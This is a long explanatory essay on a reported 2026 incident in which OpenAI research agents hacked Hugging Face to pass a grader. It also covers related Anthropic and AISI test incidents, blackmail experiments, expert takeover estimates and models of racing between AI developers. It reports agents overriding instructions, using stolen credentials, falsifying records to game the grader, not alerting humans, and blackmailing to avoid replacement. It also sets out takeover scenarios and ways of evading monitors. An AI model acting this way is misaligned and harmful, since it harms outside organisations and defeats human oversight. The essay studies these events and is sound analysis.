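The attack was real, though some people suspected a publicity stunt. Hugging Face disclosed it four days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible, and outside researchers have since read the records. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins may be right that OpenAI's first announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", as he told Straight Arrow for *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

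Those researchers spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits. They had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so the figures for how many agents took part are fairly reliable.

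Their account of why the agents acted is less certain. Many transcripts were far too long for a person to read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch Sol lying in its analysis, but isn't confident it would have caught a lie.

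OpenAI also decided what the investigation could cover. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the break-in to its own systems. The agreed questions did not include whether there had been similar incidents, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to the conclusions. METR's only payment was about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its wording.

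The investigators also could not run the research model themselves, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could study what it had done, but could not test whether it would do the same under different conditions.

### What did the agents want?

The agents' written reasoning suggests what they were trying to achieve, though it may be incomplete or inaccurate. (Saying that an agent "wanted" something here means only that its actions and reasoning were directed at it.) METR had an AI agent examine the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 as interested in credentials or shared computing, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Most had more than one reason. The main reason was learning about the grader for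 about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. METR's figures can't settle which account is right, because the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. The answer makes little difference to judging the danger, because both accounts describe agents trying to pass a test, and neither describes an agent that set out to hurt anyone.

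The agents knew they were breaking the rules. The instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated because the users who set the task had not authorised such an attack, then dropped its objection when a different agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The group was using stolen credentials at the time, but it rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, reasoning that this would be manipulating a real person.

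METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human what was happening. It found between three and six, but none of them reported it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one.

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the false entries METR found were small tests meant to fool the automatic grader. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. In one of the clearer cases, an agent described a malicious submission to Hugging Face in harmless-sounding terms. The search can't rule out more skilful concealment, which would be harder to find.

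The theory of instrumental convergence only partly fits this behaviour. As the theory predicts, the agents gathered things useful for almost any goal, such as credentials, internet access and more computing power. But they gave less priority to staying switched on. One group asked a volunteer to accept "permadeath", meaning the experiment would probably end its chances for good, and the volunteer agreed. Another agent with a large budget left reasoned that its own prospects were already close to zero, so the sacrifice was rational. This is still consistent with Omohundro's argument about the chess-playing robot, since an agent that expects to fail whatever it does has no reason to stay on.

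Training probably explains much of the rest. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating by accident, the same mistake as with the agent that put a bucket over its head, but on a much larger scale. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In a training run that contributed to the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on, and so did the more serious kinds of forbidden communication. OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both of which are useful in ordinary work.

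### Would agents do this in ordinary use?

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario" that needed several unusual conditions at once, including impossible tasks. Those tasks clearly mattered, since the 198 that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

But people often give agents impossible tasks by mistake. The first known message of this kind, in May, came from an agent whose training task required a file it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't made the task impossible on purpose. An agent asked to book seats on a full flight is in the same position. It should say that the task can't be done, and OpenAI now plans to reward agents for stopping in such cases.

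Another condition was the lack of safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often agents working on ExploitGym attack systems outside their task. OpenAI found that the rate of such attacks "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with ChatGPT's production setup, meaning the standing instructions and surrounding software that customers get. Elsewhere, the technical report attributes a drop of about the same size to the setup for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

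If the drop is real and had applied evenly to the July attack, there would have been seven attackers instead of 700, and they might never have found one another. But OpenAI's announcement gives only a ratio, not the two rates behind it. The word "can" also suggests that the drop was smaller in some of the tests. Even a low rate could lead to many incidents if customers run millions of agents.

These safeguards are also separate from the model. OpenAI ran the model without them, and any developer testing what a new model can do has a reason to do the same. Agents may therefore be most dangerous before release, inside the company that makes them. People who download an open-weight model can leave out the safeguards too. Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, makes this point in Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*, but adds that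 open models had so far shown no tendency to deceive people. Filters against hacking can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to study the attack, the safeguards blocked them, so the engineers turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

OpenAI's evidence on monitoring is more encouraging. It already had AI systems that read agents' reasoning and flagged bad behaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate was made in hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. An agent that learned to keep its plans out of its written reasoning would be much harder to catch.

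There is also some doubt about what OpenAI told the agents, because the company did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents were certainly told to hack something. But METR's account of the instructions strongly suggests that Hugging Face was not a permitted target, and the agents' reasoning shows that many of them understood this.

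### Incidents at Anthropic and in Britain

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that the company reviewed.

The agents' instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and the outside company running the tests had misunderstood each other, and the internet was open. The agents therefore reached it without escaping from anything. An agent in that position could reasonably treat the first real website it met as part of the exercise. How each model acted when it had reason to think otherwise is more useful evidence.

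Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

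Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, where it stole the company's credentials. Early on, the model had written that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

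The third was an unreleased research model. It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then identified the target as real and stopped. Anthropic sees this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases, which differed in their tasks and in the evidence available to each model.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' own part. Anthropic now thought they had shown "motivated reasoning", by explaining away evidence that the internet was real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. It has since asked METR to investigate. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth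 case and notes that all four took place in tests built by the same outside company. The article treats them as a problem with how the tests were supplied rather than with the models. That explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in late July while testing models from both companies. It had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not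 told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 isn't comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because Anthropic counted only runs in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, while AISI also counted failed attempts. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

### Staged experiments

Incidents show what agents have done, but usually not which part of the situation caused it. To find the cause, researchers need experiments in which they can change one thing at a time. The best-known are in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. The blackmail that Amodei mentions also comes from this paper.

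Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system, and that he was having an affair. The model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. Telling the models not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

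The obvious objection is that the scenario was staged. The researchers deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, and they acknowledged that putting the affair next to the plan to replace the model might have suggested the blackmail. A model trained on a lot of fiction might just continue the story. Against this, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This result is only suggestive, because the model's stated belief may not have guided its behavior.

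In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues made a broader criticism, comparing research on scheming by AI systems to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. They called for clearer hypotheses and proper controls. The blackmail study varied its conditions, so the most serious part of this criticism doesn't apply to it. But its percentages come from one carefully constructed story, so they are almost no evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real workplace.

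The models in that study are also long out of date. A more recent experiment, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, is closer to the July incident. Its researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible, then tested it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack and the AISI incident. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other organisations' simulated systems. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader.

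The researchers also ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training, and on several Claude models that were already public. None "engaged in the same degree of misaligned behaviors". The extra training was the main difference between the two versions of the model, so comparing them supports OpenAI's explanation that rewarding cheats makes agents more willing to do harm. The tests are less reassuring about the public models, because another AI model invented the results of every action, and a model might behave differently if it noticed. The researchers' wording also allows for some bad behaviour. And Anthropic was testing its own products, two of which had attacked real organisations that year.

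### Reassuring or alarming?

The agents' motive gives grounds for both reassurance and alarm. On the reassuring side, they were trying to get a passing score, not acting on a grudge against people or a plan for the world, and one accurate sentence about the grader might have stopped them. They kept to some moral limits even while committing a crime. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents treated the loss as a fault and waited for it to clear. A developer could reasonably hope to prevent most of this by no longer rewarding cheating, setting solvable tasks and reading its agents' reasoning.

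Those who are alarmed reply that a capable system can be dangerous without malice, because it will do harm in pursuing a slightly wrong aim. Here, hundreds of agents attacked a company for a test score. For this trivial goal, they overrode instructions they had understood and, in most cases, ethical doubts they had stated themselves. More capable agents with the same motive could attack a hospital or a bank. Cotra, who helped lead METR's investigation, wrote on social media that another jump of this size could be very dangerous, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied.

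The alarmed side has the better case that training does not reliably produce the intended aims. In July it failed to do so at one of the best-resourced developers in the world, providing a real example of the strange but coherent and persistent behaviours Amodei warned about. The incident is much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument, in which a system successfully resists correction. The agents evaded automatic security checks, and on 19 July agents running on a different model used keys left by earlier agents to regain control of OpenAI's software store. But nobody had tried to shut down the whole group until then. When OpenAI's staff did try, they removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and closed the message boards within hours.

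## How likely is a catastrophe, and why do experts disagree?

OpenAI's staff shut the July agents out within hours of first trying. Several prominent safety researchers doubt that people will be able to do this with much more capable agents, and in the autumn of 2026 some of them gave numerical estimates of the danger. These estimates are hard to compare because they cover different events and time periods.

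### What the estimates cover

Paul Christiano helped invent the usual method of training AI models on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing goals would control what happens on Earth, and a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He thinks many people could well die, but a takeover in this sense doesn't require extinction. He found it hard to say how high the risk was, but called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

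A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and would be significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board. The 10% estimate is compatible with the coin flip because the coin flip covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down.

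In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to. Spread evenly over ten years, his estimate is a little over 1% a year, about a tenth of Christiano's for the coming year. But Christiano's estimate is for a takeover, which could leave people alive, so their views may be closer than their numbers.

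Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after about three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), but gave no probability. Coxon was well placed to know what his colleagues thought possible, but his account is weaker evidence about whether they are right. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert believes that a substantial group at the frontier developers, though perhaps not a majority, shares Coxon's views. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he also argues that living among like-minded people distorts their forecasts.

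The worry extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reports in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

### Two forecasts with deadlines

Nobody will be able to check Hubinger's estimate for years, but two other warnings from the same months have much earlier dates.

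Cotra, who had helped investigate the July attack, wrote in late August that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a "rogue deployment" inside an AI company, running on its computers without its staff knowing. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in six months, so she explained that the hidden deployment would be only the beginning. The agents could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring. As staff handed over more of their work, the agents could come to control the development of future AI. If governments and armies depended on those systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power.

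In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he feared a swarm of agents could, in 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and that this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He was imagining agents more capable than those in July but about as misaligned.

Cotra's six-month forecast runs to late February 2027, and Amodei's covers March to September. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a lasting hidden deployment or a swarm in control of the internet. We can infer little about Cotra's forecast from this, because a successful hidden deployment would go undetected. A swarm in control of the internet would be easy to notice, but Amodei didn't expect one this soon.

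There have been smaller signs in the meantime. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose agents have intruded on outside systems. Christiano said in November that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their research on algorithms. If outsiders could get that far, capable agents that already work inside might find it even easier.

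Both forecasts are about what agents will be able to do, and either could come true without a disaster, so waiting for one is a poor way to check them. A developer could learn more by building an isolated copy of its network, telling agents to hide in it, and seeing whether its security staff found them.

### What surveys add

Christiano, Hubinger and Coxon all chose to speak publicly, so their views may not be typical. In the best-known survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 of them in 2023. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because some researchers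 gave very high probabilities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Those answers predate any agent that could do a week's work, so they don't tell us much about what researchers think now. A survey published in November 2026 found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That suggests widespread unease, but we can't infer a probability of catastrophe from it. A researcher might want a slowdown because of a 2% risk, or oppose one despite a 20% risk because they thought the slowdown would fail.

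The result also depends heavily on who answers. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the organisers asked their audience a slightly altered version of the 2023 question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

Researchers have also put the 2023 question to AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers. The models learned from largely the same human writing, including the surveys and the arguments about them, so their answers are closer to one summary of the existing debate than to 241 independent judgments.

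Individual experts differ far more than these averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists older estimates ranging from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun, a computer scientist) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety). Some of the spread is because people mean different things by "doom", but different definitions couldn't explain a factor of ten thousand.

### The case for a low estimate

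LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. He told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that the recent incidents were "totally preventable" and came from bad design and poor oversight. He said the agents had done what people asked, in sandboxes that leaked. He is right about the sandboxes, but many of the July agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits, so better sandboxes would have contained the problem without removing it.

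More generally, LeCun expects AI to progress gradually and in many areas, so that no system will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate humanity. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul in October. LeCun also said that, outside mathematics and software, present AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have. Like Amodei, LeCun has a commercial interest in this debate, because he has a new AI company of his own.

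Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they reject the idea that superintelligence would do so by itself. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI might find a promising drug in a week, but clinical trials would still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

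If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people should have time to notice failures and correct them before AI systems are running everything. But they don't rely on this alone. They expect very capable models to be widely available, including to people who would misuse them, and they see alignment as just one of many defences. They think the most neglected defence is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker was a criminal or a rogue AI agent.

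However, slow institutions mainly hold back those who need their permission. A drug company has to wait for a trial, but the agents in July used stolen credentials to avoid waiting for permission. Institutions may also offer the least protection inside frontier developers, whose staff already delegate much of their work to agents. The argument is much stronger in the physical world. Rogue agents would still need power stations, factories and people to run them, and would have to get these from organisations that change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues therefore give a better reason to doubt a sudden takeover of society than to doubt a sudden takeover of an AI company.

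The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of humans using AI to oppress and kill one another than of AI itself. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any goal. The July agents also give some reason to doubt Franzen's view, since many of them recognised a moral objection and carried on anyway.

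Franzen also expects people to have comparably powerful AI systems on their own side. That would help if those systems were reliable, but *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) gives a discouraging example from METR's investigation. One of the AI agents that METR used to analyse the attack did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was the message board where the attackers had planned the attack.

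Misuse and misalignment both add to the total risk, so being more worried about misuse isn't a reason to think the total is low. But which danger worries someone more does affect what to do about them. For example, perfectly obedient AI would remove the risk of misalignment, but it would be very useful to a dictator.

### What drives the disagreement

Much of the gap between short-term estimates could come from how fast people expect AI to improve itself. Christiano gives about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10% chance of a takeover within the year implies at least a 30% chance of one if superintelligence arrives. Someone who agreed with that 30% but put the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1% would put the risk of a takeover at about 0.3%.

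Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI. Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Lambert accepts that AI speeds up research but expects "lossy" self-improvement. He thinks models will be superhuman at some things but still lack intuition and creativity, and that people will remain a bottleneck in building models and deciding how to use computing power. Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

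Both sides can explain AI's results in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. It is less clear how much of AI research can be checked in a similar way. Some of it can, since a developer can measure whether a new training method gives a better model for the same computing power. Agents could therefore speed up progress a great deal without being able to write a good paper, though they would probably help less with deciding which ideas are worth pursuing. The evidence so far favours rapid progress on the work that can be checked, but it doesn't show whether that is enough for an intelligence explosion.

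Experts also disagree about whether alignment research can keep up with AI capabilities. Christiano expects that grading models better and no longer rewarding them for cheating will help for the next few generations. But he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are improving rapidly. Amodei is more optimistic, and thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. LeCun thinks developers can already fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, though this is a lower standard than keeping an agent honest through days of unsupervised work. The answer depends partly on how fast AI improves, because research that would be sufficient over ten years may be useless if researchers have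 only one year.

Experts also disagree about whether AI systems could turn control of computers into control of the world. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises Christiano's scenario, in which a swarm of AIs takes control of the AI company it runs in and copies itself outside the company. Billions of copies then take over infrastructure that runs on the internet and overthrow the US government. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) argues that even a superintelligent system with a motive to kill everyone would need a way to do it, and says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how it would. He adds that people who predict a war between humans and machines seem to know nothing about how wars work.

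Marcus's objection is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than takeover, and Hubinger doesn't answer it in his short post. The objection is weaker against Christiano's definition, which doesn't require everyone to die, and weaker still against Cotra's scenario, in which AI systems get much of their power from people who give it voluntarily because the systems are useful.

Finally, people disagree about whether warnings lead to correction, which Carlsmith's calculation partly depended on. The July attack was about as clear a warning as anyone could expect. Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI began fixing the particular fault by pausing some of their tests and adding monitoring, but governments still disagree about whether there is a wider problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that US lawmakers, the European Union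 and staff at AI companies called for limits in September, while President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. His administration rejected a slowdown. Cotra fears that the next swarm will conceal its actions better, in which case July may have been the last clear warning.

### What a number like 10% means

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred different days, we can count how many of them were wet. We can't do that for human extinction, so Hubinger's figure expresses how confident he is rather than a measured frequency. It is still more useful than saying that extinction "could" happen, because a person who believed it should be willing to give up a lot to reduce the risk, and we can ask whether they are.

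A year without an AI takeover would be only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone is evenly divided between two views, that the risk of a takeover is 10% a year and that it is 0.1% a year. After one year without a takeover, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to about 47%, and after ten such years to 26%. Long before then, we could learn more from whether agents start producing good open-ended research, or whether they can hide from a company's security staff when testers ask them to try.

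These estimates also depend on how people respond to them. Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development and that the true risk is therefore below 50%. If governments did slow it and no takeover followed, it would be hard to tell whether his warning had worked or had been unnecessary.

People can act without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he takes seriously the chance of AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He and Hubinger could support many of the same safeguards. A 1% chance of extinction would be intolerable by the standards of most other settings, since hardly anyone would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. The probability matters more when safety means giving something up. Slowing AI development, for example, could delay medical cures.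 Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

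## Why can competition make a careful developer less careful?

A company can accept the whole case for caution and still lose by acting on it. Suppose that companies A and B are competing for a market worth 100, and each chooses between developing AI cautiously and racing. If they go at the same speed, they share the market equally, but a company that races against a cautious one takes 80 and leaves 20. Racing may also cause a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The chance of this is 10% if one company races and 20% if both do. Each company's expected payoff is its share of the market times the chance of avoiding disaster (A's payoff comes first):

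| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |

If B is cautious, A gets 72 by racing and 50 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 18 by being cautious. Racing is better for A by 22 in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both companies will therefore race and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

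Now suppose that racing is much more dangerous, with a 40% chance of disaster if one company races and 60% if both do:

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| **A races** | 48, 12 | 20, 20 |

A still does better by racing if B races. But if B is cautious, A now does slightly better by being cautious too, because a bigger share isn't worth much when the whole market may disappear. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all work together, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. The companies may both settle on caution or both on racing, and in either case neither has a reason to change on its own.

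Assurance that a rival will be cautious can be enough in the stag hunt, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if B is certain that A will be cautious, B gets 72 by racing and only 50 by being cautious. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty of more than 22 for racing. In the stag hunt, each company needs only enough confidence in the other. If A thinks B will be cautious with probability p, caution is worth 50p + 12(1 − p) to A and racing is worth 48p + 20(1 − p). Caution is better when p is above 80%.

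*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the same kind of comparison to find what makes cooperation easier. Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other more, gain more from mutual caution, lose less when a rival doesn't return their caution, gain less by exploiting a cautious rival, or suffer more when everyone races. For example, if a cautious company facing a racing rival got 16 in the second table instead of 12, it would need to be only 67% confident that its rival would be cautious, down from 80%.

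More danger can even remove the reason to race. If the chance of disaster were 60% with one company racing and 90% with both, a company whose rival was racing would get 8 by being cautious and 5 by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic model where two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the danger is low, the firms can only end up racing. When it is moderate, they may end up racing or keeping pace with safety research. When it is high, racing is no longer stable.

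But each company acts on its own estimate of the danger, and experts' estimates differ widely. A company that agrees with LeCun may think the first table describes its situation, while one that agrees with Christiano thinks the second does. In that case, assurances from the worried company would not slow the other down.

### Which game are AI companies playing?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a company is probably better off accelerating whatever its competitors do. It may capture the whole market if they hold back, and it may become obsolete if they accelerate and it doesn't. Both reasons concern the company's market position. They fit the first table well, but in the second, a large enough risk of disaster makes holding back the better choice when competitors also hold back.

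The heads of two frontier developers have described something closer to a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so", he said, and Amodei agreed. Their answers are only weak evidence of a stag hunt. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that bound everyone, because it would get 50 instead of 40.

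Martin (2026) writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, they are in a stag hunt. Martin also describes a pressure that neither table includes. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and AI stocks fell in the week that their leaders called for a slowdown. A company might therefore lose money by slowing down even if its rivals did the same.

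*Racing to Ruin* distinguishes the two games by comparing the percentage by which a little more development would raise a firm's profits with the risk of disaster it would add. If another month would raise profits by 5% and add a 1% risk of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the month would raise profits by 1% and add a 5% risk, the firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. When firms can see each other stop immediately, they never go far past the point where the risk outweighs the profit, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. When they find out only after a delay, each prefers to stop second, and they may never stop.

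### The fastest team wins

Real developers can choose how much caution to give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster then depends only on the winner's level of safety and equals 1 − s.

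A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can stay behind and hope that the leader's project succeeds, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking is better if

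s − Δ > s(1 − e), or, rearranged, s > Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake is therefore Δ/e. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues state the same rule for any number of teams, with Δ as the gap between the top two.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. At that point the second team gains nothing by overtaking. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it, and overtaking is worth the same because it would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. If enmity is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%.

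In this model, competition makes a careful developer less careful without changing what it believes or wants. The leader may be as worried about disaster as anyone, but with enmity of 0.5, it accepts a 60% risk because, if it were more careful, the second team would win with a safety level of about 0.2, and the risk would be 80%.

### More teams and more information

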